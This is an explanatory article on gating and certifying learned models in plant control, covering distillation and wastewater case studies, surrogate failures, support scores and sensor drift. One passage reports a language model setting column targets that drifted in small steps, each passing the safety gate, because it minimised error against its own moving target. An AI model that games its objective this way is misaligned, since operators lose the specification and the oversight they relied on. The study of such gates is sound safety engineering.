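# Safe abstention and certification for learned models in industrial process control

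## Learned models in plant control and the decision to trust them

In industrial process control, safe abstention means declining to act on a learned model's output when too little evidence supports it, and leaving the plant to another controller or a person. Certification means stating that an action or a controller is safe, along with the assumptions and error rate under which that claim holds. Both matter in refineries, chemical works and wastewater plants because these increasingly use models learned from data to predict how a process will respond and to choose its operating targets. A gate is a check between the model and the plant that either lets a prediction or proposed action through or abstains. Most of the direct evidence on gates comes from 2026 studies that used simulators or recorded plant data.

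### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises from a boiler at the bottom, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and part of that liquid (the reflux) runs back down. A light product leaves at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. Researchers often use a simulated column, Column A, with 40 stages and a specification of 99% light component in the top product and 1% in the bottom product. Coupling makes the column hard to control, because each of its two main inputs, the reflux and the boiling rate, changes both purities.

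The lowest layer of control consists of instruments and valves, and the regulatory loops sit just above it. Each loop has a sensor, a controller and a valve. The controller compares the measured value with its target, the setpoint, and moves the valve to reduce the error between them. The most common type is the PID controller, which adds three terms proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), puts the number of PID loops in the world at about 5 billion. On the column, simple loops control the liquid levels at the top and bottom, and in the simplest arrangement two more control the purities.

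*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes a supervisory layer that chooses the setpoints and, above it, an optimisation layer that finds the cheapest operating point. Most plants have no automatic optimisation layer, so people do the optimisation or it is built into the supervisory layer. Because the layers run at different speeds, engineers can design them separately. The usual advice is to make each layer at least four or five times faster than the one above it, since otherwise the two start to interfere with each other.

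The supervisory layer is a natural place for a learned component. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a large language model proposes new purity targets for Column A every five minutes, and the layer below turns them into reflux and boiling rates. The language model doesn't operate the valves directly, which slows any damage it might do but doesn't rule it out.

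Refineries and petrochemical plants commonly use model predictive control (MPC) at this level. It came into industrial use in the 1970s and, by Skogestad's account, spread to other process industries much more slowly than people had expected. An MPC controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state of the plant.
2. Use a model to predict the next N time steps, and search for the sequence of inputs that gives the lowest cost while keeping within the limits.
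3. Apply only the first input of that sequence.
4. At the next time step, measure again and solve the whole problem afresh.

The window of N steps moves forward with every repeat, hence the name "receding horizon". Johnson, Wohlgemuth and Lucia (2025), in *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization*, write the search in step 2 as

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l(s_k,u_k) + V_f(s_N)\quad \text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,u_k),\quad s_k\in S,\quad u_k\in U$$

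Here s is the state, u the inputs, l the cost of each step and V_f the cost of the final state. S and U are the limits on states and inputs. The model f makes every prediction, and the re-measurement in step 4 corrects its errors only after they have reached the plant. The method can work very well. Rosenthal found that, at Column A's normal operating point, the accumulated purity error was 0.836 with carefully tuned PID loops and 0.122 with a linear MPC.

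The safety shutdown system is separate from all these layers. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set limit and brings the plant to a safe state. An interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard, regardless of who or what ordered it. Under guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, protective systems should be sufficiently independent of the control system. For control equipment outside the safety system, the lowest failure rate that may be claimed is one in 100,000 hours, or about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. An operator who must respond correctly to a demand is typically assumed to fail one time in ten. A gate written into ordinary control software is outside the safety system. It may reduce how often the trip has to act, but it cannot replace the trip.

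The layers also share a weakness in their dependence on instruments. In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during start-up, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), a digest by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reported that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning before the start-up. The CSB told the refinery to give its towers multiple level indicators and suitable automatic controls. No learned model was involved, but a gate that relied on the same level indicator would have received the same faulty readings.

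### Surrogate models and why they fail outside their data

A surrogate model is a fast model, learned from data, that stands in for the plant or for a slow physical simulation. The main reason to use one is that the optimiser in step 2 above has to run the model many times within each control interval. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, 2026), the physical simulation of a laser moving over steel needs about 41 seconds to compute 0.05 seconds of heating. The surrogate, a neural network that predicts the next five time steps at once, runs more than a thousand times faster than the equivalent simulation steps.

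Learned surrogates can be slower than physical models, though. Johnson and colleagues compared the two on two simulated crystallisers, vessels that grow crystals of a chosen size from solution. For a long tubular crystalliser, the physical model was too complex to use in the controller, but a surrogate worked there, taking 0.43 seconds of computing time and breaking no limits. For a simpler two-stage crystalliser, the surrogate took 3.05 seconds against 0.14 for the physical model and gave slightly worse control, so they advise against using it there.

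How much harm a bad surrogate can do depends on what the plant uses it for. The least risky use is to supply first guesses. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) uses a surrogate to solve a light version of the control problem for a simulated nuclear reactor, then starts the search with the full model from that answer, so a poor guess mostly adds computing time. At the other extreme, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes replacing the optimisation layer or the MPC outright with a learned function that supplies the setpoints or the control law itself.

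All surrogates have a limited range. Training fits the model to the available data but barely constrains it elsewhere, whereas a physical model still conserves mass and energy under conditions nobody has measured. The range of plant conditions and actions that the data cover well is called the support. Johnson and colleagues state that a data-based model is valid only for interpolation.

A learned model can mislead even when each variable stays within its training range. Suppose a distillation column's operators have always raised the boiling rate when the cooling water warmed up in summer. A model fitted to those records can attribute part of the boiling rate's effect to the water temperature, and its predictions will look fine until one changes without the other. *Stable Learning for Trustworthy Modeling in Industrial Processes With Small Samples* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows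 algebraically that correlation between the variables that cause an outcome and those that merely accompany it biases the estimated effects of both. Its method reweights the training samples to break such correlations, and on data from a commercial refinery unit the full method cut the error by 41.5% against the strongest competing model. The method still needs training data that cover the operating range adequately, which a small plant archive may lack.

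An optimiser makes a surrogate model's errors more harmful. It searches for the inputs with the lowest predicted cost, and the predicted cost can be low either because the inputs are good or because the surrogate is wrong about them. The search cannot distinguish the two cases, so it tends to drift towards inputs whose cost the surrogate underestimates. Common defences are to confine the search to regions where the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is low or, more simply, to penalise large changes in the inputs.

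In the laser study, the controller had to keep the peak temperature between 760 and 800 K. Halilovic and colleagues first trained a surrogate only on smooth back-and-forth and spiral paths. At a sharp reversal on an unfamiliar path, it predicted a peak 91 K too low, an error more than twice the width of the permitted window. When they rebuilt the training set at the same size, with 40% of the simulations on paths full of corners, the error fell to 1.4 K, although the test path was still new to the model. Their other finding is more worrying for anyone choosing a model by its test score. Two surrogates with almost the same error on recorded data behaved very differently in closed loop, where their outputs changed the plant and therefore their own later inputs. Randomly generated test data seldom reached the conditions in which the surrogate failed, but the controller operated in them all the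 time. The plant was a physical simulation without measurement noise, so a real machine could well be harder to control.

### Refusing while the process keeps running

The idea of letting a model abstain comes from classification, where it is called selective prediction. The classifier answers only when it is confident enough, which reduces its coverage (the share of cases it decides) but lowers its error rate on the cases it answers. If it abstains on a medical scan, the scan stays the same until a doctor reads it.

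Feed keeps arriving and liquid keeps boiling in a column after a refusal, so an operator or a fallback controller (a trusted conventional controller) has to take over. Holding the last setpoint is also a decision, and a poor one if conditions have changed. In Rosenthal's set-up, the gate replaces a refused proposal with the last target it accepted. At one low-feed operating point, it refused the first proposal in all 50 simulated runs, and every run ended immediately because there was no earlier target to return to. A real column would need a working alternative already in place.

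A refusal also changes the learned model's later inputs, because the fallback steers the plant to different temperatures and compositions than the model would have, whereas a classifier that skips some scans leaves the rest unchanged. This feedback is one reason why error rates measured on a fixed set of recorded cases do not carry over directly to a plant under control.

### What a gate judges and how it errs

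At its narrowest, a gate checks one prediction, such as whether a forecast of the top purity half an hour from now is accurate enough to use. A gate can also check one proposed action. Rosenthal's gate simulates 30 minutes of operation under the proposed targets and tests the result against nine limits. At its broadest, a gate checks a whole controller, across all the states it may encounter, before anyone switches it on.

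Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. The two laser surrogates had nearly equal prediction errors but produced very different control. On Column A, the language model sometimes drifted away from the specification in small steps, each of which passed all nine limits in the gate's simulation. The gate checked each proposal separately, so it did not evaluate the sequence as a whole.

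A gate at any level can make two kinds of error. It can let through an action that breaks a safety or quality limit (an unsafe acceptance), or it can block an action that would have been fine (a needless refusal). Both can happen in aeration at a wastewater plant, where bacteria in the tank need oxygen. Too little air risks illegal discharges and bursts of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas, while too much wastes electricity. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes a low-oxygen setting for which a surrogate model predicted a nitrous oxide peak of 0.0426, under the limit of 0.0465. A detailed mechanistic simulator, treated as the truth, gave 0.0599. Acting on the surrogate alone would have been an unsafe acceptance. A test of familiarity would not have prevented it, because the action lay within the surrogate's support, but a further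 check in the paper did catch it. A needless refusal would be rejecting a harmless energy-saving setting because nobody had tried it before.

A stricter threshold reduces unsafe acceptances but increases needless refusals, and a gate that refuses everything is safe but useless. In their main results, Simethy and colleagues weight an unsafe acceptance four times as heavily as a needless refusal. That ratio is a choice, and a much higher one might be reasonable for a plant with toxic inventory.

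### Three things called a certificate

People in this field use "certificate" to mean a mathematical proof, a statistical guarantee or an engineering judgement, and the differences matter most when something goes wrong.

A proof covers every case within its assumptions. In robust MPC, the designer assumes that a disturbance stays inside a bounded set and aims to guarantee that the process stays within its limits for every value in that set. If the feed changes by more than the bound, the proof is still correct, but its guarantee no longer covers the column. A proof about the surrogate likewise doesn't cover the plant unless someone has bounded the gap between the two.

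A statistical guarantee permits errors but limits how often they occur. Stochastic MPC, for example, keeps the plant within its limits with a stated probability. Many recent gates use conformal methods, which derive a threshold from a calibration set held out of training. Statistical guarantees apply over many cases and give no particular assurance about a single one, such as one feed change. They usually also assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Plant records easily break this assumption because each minute resembles the one before. Simethy and colleagues calibrated their thresholds for one full-scale Danish plant on 64 windows of data, and they caution that sensor drift or a process change can make such a set unrepresentative.

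Engineering judgement covers claims that tests and experience support but no theorem proves. Halilovic and colleagues tightened the laser's upper temperature limit by 13 K and then saw no violation of the true limit on any path they tested. This is good evidence for those paths, but applying it to another path requires judging that the new path is similar enough. HSE's one-in-ten figure for operators is also an engineering judgement, used as a working assumption for well-designed systems.

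In practice, a certificate often combines proof, estimate and judgement. The proof may depend on an error bound estimated from data, and the estimate may depend on a judgement that the data were representative, so the whole claim is then no stronger than that judgement.

An engineer who wants to put a gate on the column starts with a check that takes little computation, which is whether the present state and the proposed setpoints resemble the data. The next check simulates the proposal before it is carried out. Both checks produce scores, and the engineer uses the calibration set to choose thresholds for them. The engineer then decides what runs the column after a refusal and what evidence is enough to reopen the gate and let the learned model act again. The cost of refusals can be calculated only after these decisions. A trial in shadow mode follows, in which the system runs on plant data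 but its output doesn't affect the plant. If the claim concerns a whole controller, its certificate has to be ready before the controller is switched on. The plant then goes live in stages, within what standards and regulators require.

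## Checking whether the plant and the proposed action resemble the data

The first check computes a score that rises as the state and setpoints become less like the data, and it requires no forecast. If the score passes a threshold, the gate abstains. On a distillation column, the score might cover the last hour of temperatures, flows and purities, plus the proposed purity targets. Engineers first standardise each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a flow in kilograms per hour would outweigh a purity that varies by a fraction of a percent. The standardised values form a list, x.

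### Distance from past operation

Process engineers have monitored plants with principal component analysis (PCA) for decades. PCA uses the fact that plant measurements tend to move together. It finds the few directions p₁ to p_a along which the training data vary most, and the variance λ_i along each. A new observation has the coordinate t_i = p_i · x in direction i, and two statistics summarise it:

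$$T^2=\sum_{i=1}^{a}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad Q=\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i=1}^{a}t_i\,p_i\Big\rVert^2$$

Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant has moved along the directions in which it usually varies, relative to the usual spread. The residual statistic Q measures how far it has departed from those directions.

Suppose the column's reflux and boiling rate have a correlation of 0.9, and PCA keeps only the direction in which both rise together. The variance is 1.9 along that direction and 0.1 across it. If both variables rise by two standard deviations, T² is 4.2 and Q is zero, which indicates a large change that follows the usual correlation. If the reflux rises by 1.5 standard deviations while the boiling rate falls by 1.5, T² is zero but Q is 4.5, or 45 times its training average. Neither variable would look unusual by itself, and a gate that used only T² would miss the change in their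 relationship.

Both statistics assume that data from normal operation form one flat cloud. If a column spends half its time making one product and half making another, the midpoint between the two settings gets a T² of zero, even if the column has never run there. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) points out that data from a plant under feedback control probably lie on a curved surface, whereas PCA suits flat ones.

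Keeping every direction removes the need for Q and turns T² into the squared Mahalanobis distance. Computing that distance involves dividing by some very small variances, which are estimated badly from a short data record. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the distance detected 100% of the unfamiliar cases at every threshold tried but tended to overfit its calibration set. Although that system isn't used for process control, the small-sample problem is the same.

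Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It averages the distance from x to the k closest records:

$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\lVert x-x^{(i)}\rVert$$

Here N_k(x) is the set of those k records. The untried midpoint between two products now correctly gets a high score. But the score weights every variable equally, whether or not it matters. Twenty irrelevant, independent sensors add about 40 to the squared distance between two randomly chosen records, while a shift of three standard deviations in the one critical temperature adds only about 9. The score also doesn't depend on a record's age, so a record from before a catalyst change counts as much as one from yesterday.

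### Uncertainty from the model itself

A Gaussian process is a type of surrogate that predicts by similarity to past records and supplies a variance with each prediction:

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The function k gives the similarity of two inputs. K holds the similarities among the training inputs, k_* holds those between x and the training inputs, and σ_n² is the measurement noise. The variance is low near the training data and returns to its starting value far from it.

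The measured outputs don't appear in this formula. Once the engineer has fixed the similarity function, the variance depends only on where the data lie, so it is in effect another distance score. If fouling changes how the column responds, the variance at a familiar setting stays low while the predictions go wrong. The variance also depends on the length scale, which is the distance over which the model assumes the process behaves similarly. With one noise-free record and the usual bell-shaped similarity function, a point two length scales from that record keeps 98% of the starting variance. Doubling the assumed length scale reduces that to 63% without any new data. Exact computation also becomes impractical for long plant histories, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of records.

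Ensemble disagreement works with almost any surrogate. The engineer trains M models from different random starts or on different samples of the data, and measures the spread of their predictions f_m around their mean:

$$s^2(x)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

The models should agree where data are plentiful and can differ more elsewhere. But agreement isn't evidence that they are right when they all learned from the same records. For the column whose operators always raised the boiling rate in warm weather, every model can be wrong about the boiling rate's effect in the same way.

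In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested how such scores behave when conditions drift. With a useful score, the accepted predictions should become more accurate each time the threshold gets stricter. On film ratings split by date, a score based on the number of past observations broke this rule three times, no better than abstaining at random. Ensemble disagreement and features recording the data's recency reduced the failures to one or two. Film ratings are very different from refinery data, but the same mechanism applies, because a large amount of old data can describe a plant that has since changed.

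### Comparisons on benchmark and real plants

Most process-industry comparisons of these scores come from fault detection, where the task is to notice when a plant has left normal operation. The standard benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The version in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) has 20 simulated faults and a reading every three minutes. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports that the benchmark's data are considerably better behaved than real plant data and that most advanced methods have not been validated on real plants.

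Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, measured how much that matters. The study applied artificial disturbances, built the same way each time, to recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. It compared 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one and a half false alarms a day for a check run every minute. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances, while the neural detectors reached 0.89 or better on only two. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst.

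The ranking of detectors on the simulator correlated with their ranking on the real facility. So a simulator may help an engineer shortlist scores, but not predict their detection rates. Blakely also describes an earlier benchmark in which Hartung and colleagues ran 30 methods on Tennessee Eastman and two pilot plants. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed with the metric and the plant scenario, so even the shortlist should be broad.

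Operating mode matters as well. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one mode of the Tennessee Eastman benchmark may not work in another. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compared one detector for all products with a separate detector for each, on an extended version of the benchmark with 28 faults. Separate detectors raised the F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.46 to 0.53. They also raised the chance that a faulty sample scored higher than a normal one from 0.68 to 0.72. These are modest gains on weak detectors, but they suggest that what counts as normal depends on what the plant is making.

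All these studies score the measured state of the plant. A gate also has to score an action before it is taken, and a good fault detector may not do that well.

### The Aalborg wastewater study

Simethy and colleagues, at Aalborg University in Denmark, do score proposed actions. Their May 2026 study uses records from two full-scale Danish wastewater plants:

| | Avedøre | Agtrup |
|---|---|---|
| Location | near Copenhagen | Kolding |
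| Capacity (population equivalents) | 350,000 | 125,000 |
| Period | June 2022 to June 2024 | August 2021 to August 2023 |
| Time steps | 906,815 | 525,600 |
| Missing readings | about 43% | none after filling |
| Main interest | nitrous oxide, ammonium | phosphate, ammonium |

A population equivalent is the pollution load of one person. The Avedøre data cover 16 variables from one tank, including ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, dissolved oxygen, suspended solids, valve positions, oxygen setpoints and inflow. Agtrup removes phosphorus with bacteria and metal salts. The plant's record has no gaps because Mohammadi, Rani and colleagues replaced missing, negative and poor-quality readings with the last good value (*Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System*, 2024). When it needed to know the true result of an untried action, the Aalborg team used Benchmark Simulation Model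 No. 2 (BSM2), a mechanistic simulator of a whole treatment plant.

The surrogate itself reads a stretch of recent history, condenses it into a hidden state z, and then rolls that state forward under a planned sequence of controls u and a forecast of disturbances w. Each step adds up separate contributions:

$$\Delta z_t=A(\gamma_t)z_t+B(\gamma_t)u_t+E(\gamma_t)w_t+d(\gamma_t)+h(z_t,u_t,w_t;\gamma_t)$$

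The matrices A, B and E give the effects of the state, controls and disturbances, d is an offset, and h adds nonlinear responses. All of them vary with γ, a short summary of operating conditions. The model blends three such equations, one for each learned operating regime. This structure lets an engineer see how much of a predicted change came from a particular input, such as the oxygen setpoint. The model was almost as accurate as an opaque version, with an average error of 0.650 against 0.644 over ten training runs on Avedøre.

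That opaque version comes from Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*. In a sample of 64 windows, its forecasts of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen beat holding the last known value throughout a 33-hour run, but its nitrous oxide forecasts did not. That is a concern for a gate meant to prevent nitrous oxide peaks, although the gate tests used much shorter runs.

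### Judging the action given the context

The study's support score has one part for the context, meaning recent plant history, and one for the action, meaning the planned controls. Let φ_c and φ_a be standardised numerical summaries of the two. The gate first finds the k = 10 windows in the calibration set whose contexts are closest to the present one, and calls that set N. It then computes:

$$\sigma_{\text{ctx}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N}\lVert\phi_c-\phi_c^{(i)}\rVert,\qquad
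\sigma_{\text{act}|\text{ctx}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N}\lVert\phi_a-\phi_a^{(i)}\rVert$$

$$\sigma_{\text{supp}}=0.35\,\sigma_{\text{ctx}}+0.65\,\sigma_{\text{act}|\text{ctx}}$$

The second sum compares the proposed action only with what the plant did in those ten similar situations. The scenario counts as supported if the score is no higher than the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

A reduced version with six records and three neighbours shows why the condition matters. The numbers are standard deviations from average.

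| Record | Ammonium load | Oxygen setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The plant has always used little air at low load and a lot at high load. The load is now 1.0, and someone proposes a setpoint of −1.0 to save electricity. That setpoint is unusual for this load, even though the three closest past setpoints are only 0.07 away on average. Records 4, 5 and 6 have similar loads. Using these records, the context distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07, and the action distance is (1.9 + 2.1 + 2.0)/3 = 2.0. The support score is 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.65 × 2.0 = 1.32, compared with 0.07 for a setpoint of 1.0.

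A single nearest-neighbour distance over load and setpoint together would also catch this case. But with dozens of context features and only a few controls, the context would dominate that distance. The separate weight of 0.65 prevents this. Simethy and colleagues used the same weights at both plants instead of tuning them for each.

The score uses ten neighbours, nearly a sixth of Avedøre's 64 calibration windows, so in a rarely visited condition some of them will not be very similar. Averaging over the neighbours' actions can also give an untried action the same score as a tried one. If five neighbours used a setpoint of −1 and five used +1, proposals of 0 and +1 both have an average distance of 1.0, even though no neighbour used 0. Measuring the distance to only the closest two or three of those actions would separate the two proposals.

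### Familiar but unsafe, new but safe

Even a perfect support score would measure only how often the plant has done something similar. The records include periods of poor operation, so if operators have often cut the air too far, doing so again would score as well supported.

Simethy and colleagues found that, in BSM2, always choosing the action closest to the training data led to an action that the mechanistic simulator marked unsafe in all three groups of scenarios, because the most familiar actions were aggressive low-oxygen settings. The sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate runs from 29% to 100%, but it shows that choosing the most familiar action can be the wrong policy.

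A surrogate can also be wrong about familiar actions. In their earlier paper, Simethy and colleagues changed only the Avedøre oxygen setpoint, by 0.2 mg/L, in two recorded situations. Lowering the setpoint reduced the predicted ammonium at the end of the run by 1.9 and 2.3 units, and raising it increased the prediction. Bacteria need oxygen to remove ammonium, so lowering the setpoint would usually be expected to increase ammonium. The plant switches between aerated and unaerated phases, which complicates the chemistry, and Simethy and colleagues describe the responses as learned associations, not causal guarantees. A plausible explanation is that the plant's own controls add air when ammonium is high, and the surrogate learned that the two go together. A support check would probably pass a change as small as 0.2 mg/L.

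A support check can also reject safe actions, which costs money but doesn't compromise safety. A cautiously run plant never operates in much of its safe range, so the check rejects harmless improvements there, and those rejections prevent the plant from collecting the data that would let the check accept them. On recorded data from the two plants, the support score erred mainly by accepting unsafe actions at Avedøre and by rejecting safe ones at Agtrup, and moving the threshold can't fix both problems at once.

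### When the sensors are wrong

A support score compares current sensor readings with recorded ones, so a sensor fault can raise or lower it. In the six-record example, suppose the ammonium sensor reads −1.0 when the true load is 1.0. The gate then finds records 1, 2 and 3 as neighbours, and the low-air proposal scores 0.07 instead of 1.32, so the gate would accept an action it should refuse. A fault in the other direction could make the gate refuse a sensible action.

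Such faults are common. In *Exploring data quality and seasonal variations of N2O in wastewater treatment*, Hansen, Stentoft and colleagues (2024) examined data collected at four Danish plants, including Avedøre, from 2018 to early 2023. Fifteen of 18 nitrous oxide and oxygen sensors showed drift or bias. One nitrous oxide sensor at the Skanderborg plant read as much as 0.33 mg/L too low. At Avedøre, one oxygen sensor's offset reached 0.38 mg/L, nearly twice the setpoint change in the what-if test.

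Sensor drift in the calibration set is harder to notice. If a sensor read low while the plant collected that set, low readings count as normal, and recalibrating the sensor may cause a run of refusals. An engineer could use maintenance records to allow for this, but none of the four plants stored the dates of calibrations or sensor replacements.

Frozen readings are particularly dangerous because they look steady. Filling gaps with the last good value, as at Agtrup, adds artificially steady stretches to the data. Hansen and colleagues warn that this can give a misleading impression of stability while the process is changing. If a sensor later freezes at an ordinary value, its readings will closely resemble the recorded data.

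A reading flagged as missing may do less harm than a wrong one. Simethy and colleagues withheld recent readings from the Avedøre surrogate and flagged them as missing. Withholding the last 60 ammonium readings raised the ammonium error by 2.2%. Withholding the last 360 steps of four variables raised the error most for nitrate, by 9.6%. This test covered forecasts but not the support score, and unreliable readings from a drifting sensor are not flagged in this way.

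A gate should therefore check the sensors before it computes a support score. Q can help because one drifting sensor usually breaks its normal relationship with the others, although several sensors drifting together may preserve those relationships. Some processes also have a natural reference point. In these Danish plants, oxygen and nitrous oxide regularly fall to zero as the tanks cycle, so Hansen and colleagues could identify drift when a sensor's minimum stayed above zero or fell below it. Ammonium and nitrate have no such reference. Agtrup's control system stores a good-or-bad flag with every measurement. A gate could use that flag to abstain when a reading it depends on is bad, instead of filling in the last good value.

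## Testing a proposed action in simulation before carrying it out

A support score measures how unusual an action is, but judging its effect on the plant requires a forecast. If the engineers have a simulator they trust, the gate can copy the plant's current state into it, run the proposed action and check for limit violations. Many plants have no such simulator, or have one that is too slow to run between decisions. The gate then has only the surrogate, whose forecasts are in doubt, and can at most test whether those forecasts are consistent with one another.

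Simulation catches errors that simpler rules miss. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares it with checks on the plant's structure, which confirm, for example, that a named valve exists or that the plant can reach the next operating mode. Those checks take almost no computation, but only a forecast of the plant's dynamics will show that a temperature target, though a valid number, is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum.

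### Running the proposal on a copy of the column

Rosenthal's July 2026 study of Column A describes such a gate in detail. Each time the language model proposes new purity targets, the gate does the following:

1. It copies the column's state, which consists of 82 numbers giving the composition and amount of liquid along the column.
2. It runs the copy forward for 30 minutes, or six decision cycles, under the proposed targets. The controllers below work as usual, and the feed stays as it was at the moment of copying.
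3. It measures how far the simulated column stays inside each of nine limits.
4. If every limit holds, the proposal goes to the column's controllers. If not, the gate sends them the last target it accepted, and it records the broken limit, all nine margins, the rejected proposal and the substitute.

Let g_j(t) be the distance inside limit j at time t, which turns negative once the column has crossed that limit. The gate accepts the proposal if

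$$\min_{1\le j\le 9}\ \min_{0\le t\le 30}\ g_j(t)\ \ge\ -10^{-6}$$

Rosenthal added the small tolerance during the evaluation because rounding errors in the simulator had triggered a block. The nine limits cover the purity of both products, the liquid levels at the top and bottom, the working range of the valves, and physical impossibilities such as negative flows. The light component must make up between 97% and 99% of the top product and no more than 3% of the bottom product. The gate blocks the proposal if the simulation fails to run. It contains no learned component, so anyone with the simulator, the limits and the tolerance can reproduce each decision.

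Rosenthal ran the column four ways: with PID loops at fixed setpoints, with linear MPC, with the language model setting targets for the MPC, and with that last setup plus the gate. The final two setups differ only in the gate, so comparing them measures its effect.

Without the gate, the language model did much better than MPC alone across 16 operating points at bringing the column to specification from an unusual starting point, with a 95th-percentile accumulated error of 58.6 against 162.1. When the column started on specification and the feed changed, the language model's error was about ten times higher than MPC's, at 3.90 against 0.38. Rosenthal concludes that MPC should handle routine regulation and that a gated language model should be used only when the column needs new targets.

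The gate helped most at an operating point with 20% more feed than normal, after the feed had risen by a further 20%. Over ten one-hour runs, the median accumulated error fell from 6.40 without the gate to 0.49 with it, and the 95th percentile fell from 11.46 to 0.77. These errors are in mole fraction times minutes, so the medians correspond to average mole fraction errors of about 0.11 and 0.008 over the hour. Six of the ten runs without the gate went badly wrong and four did not, so the 95% confidence interval for the ungated median is wide, from 0.28 to 11.46. At a second operating point with the same high feed, the gate cut the median from 2.41 to 0.51.

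### Drift that passes every check

The six bad runs had the same cause. The prompt instructed the language model to minimise the accumulated error but didn't make clear that this meant the error from the operator's specification. When the feed change pushed the bottom product off specification, the language model moved its target to match the product. This left the lower-level controllers with less error to correct, so the product drifted further and the language model moved the target again. In one ungated run, the light component in the bottom product was heading for 69%.

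The gate stopped this drift late. Suppose the target for the bottom product starts at 1% light component and rises by 0.4 percentage points every five minutes. Targets of 1.4%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.6% all pass, because the product stays below the 3% limit when each target is simulated for 30 minutes. The gate tests each target as if it would stay in force for that half hour, but the danger comes from later targets that the language model hasn't yet proposed. In Rosenthal's runs, the early steps of the drift passed with all nine margins positive.

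By the time the gate rejects a target, the last accepted target, which it uses instead, has also drifted. In the example, that target is 2.6% or slightly higher, so the column keeps running with more than twice the impurity it should have. Rosenthal calls this containment without recovery. The column did not return to within 0.001 of its specification before the hour ended in any of the runs examined, gated or ungated.

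The gate can prevent a recovery. In a first round of tests, 7 of its 48 blocks at the two high-feed points stopped the language model from returning to the specification. In one case, the simulated return produced a negative flow, so the gate held the drifted target instead. A repeat of the tests had no such case among 47 blocks, which suggests that the problem depends on how each run unfolds.

Rosenthal got better results without the gate by adding one clarifying instruction to the language model's prompt. None of the ten runs drifted, and the median error at the worst point fell to 0.126, about a quarter of the error with the gate. That result comes from a single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an engineer can't count on spotting every ambiguity in advance. A fixed cap on how far any target may move from the operator's specification would be a sensible addition to the gate, since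 it limits the total drift however small the steps are. Also simulating the language model's next five decisions would address the cause more directly, but it would need several more calls for every proposal, and the simulated decisions could differ from its later ones.

### A specification placed on a limit

Of the 590 blocks in the main gate tests, 534 came from the upper limit on the top product's purity and had nothing to do with drift. That limit is 99% light component, the same as the product's specification. After several of the feed changes, the MPC settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above that value. This excess is trivial for product quality but is 36 to 630 times the gate's tolerance.

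This also explains the low-feed operating point where all 50 runs ended at the first proposal. The language model had proposed the specification itself. In the simulation, the controllers overshot 99% by 0.0005 within six seconds, so the gate rejected the proposal before the feed change that the run was meant to test. The gate made Column A inoperable at the point where the column ran best, although it kept the column running at the points where the language model performed badly.

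At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals in three of the five scenarios. In each of those runs, the first proposal was the specification, which passed, and the gate then replaced every later proposal with it. The language model therefore had no influence on the column after the first five minutes, and ten runs with different random seeds gave identical results. The accumulated error was no higher than without the gate, and after a 20% fall in feed it was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

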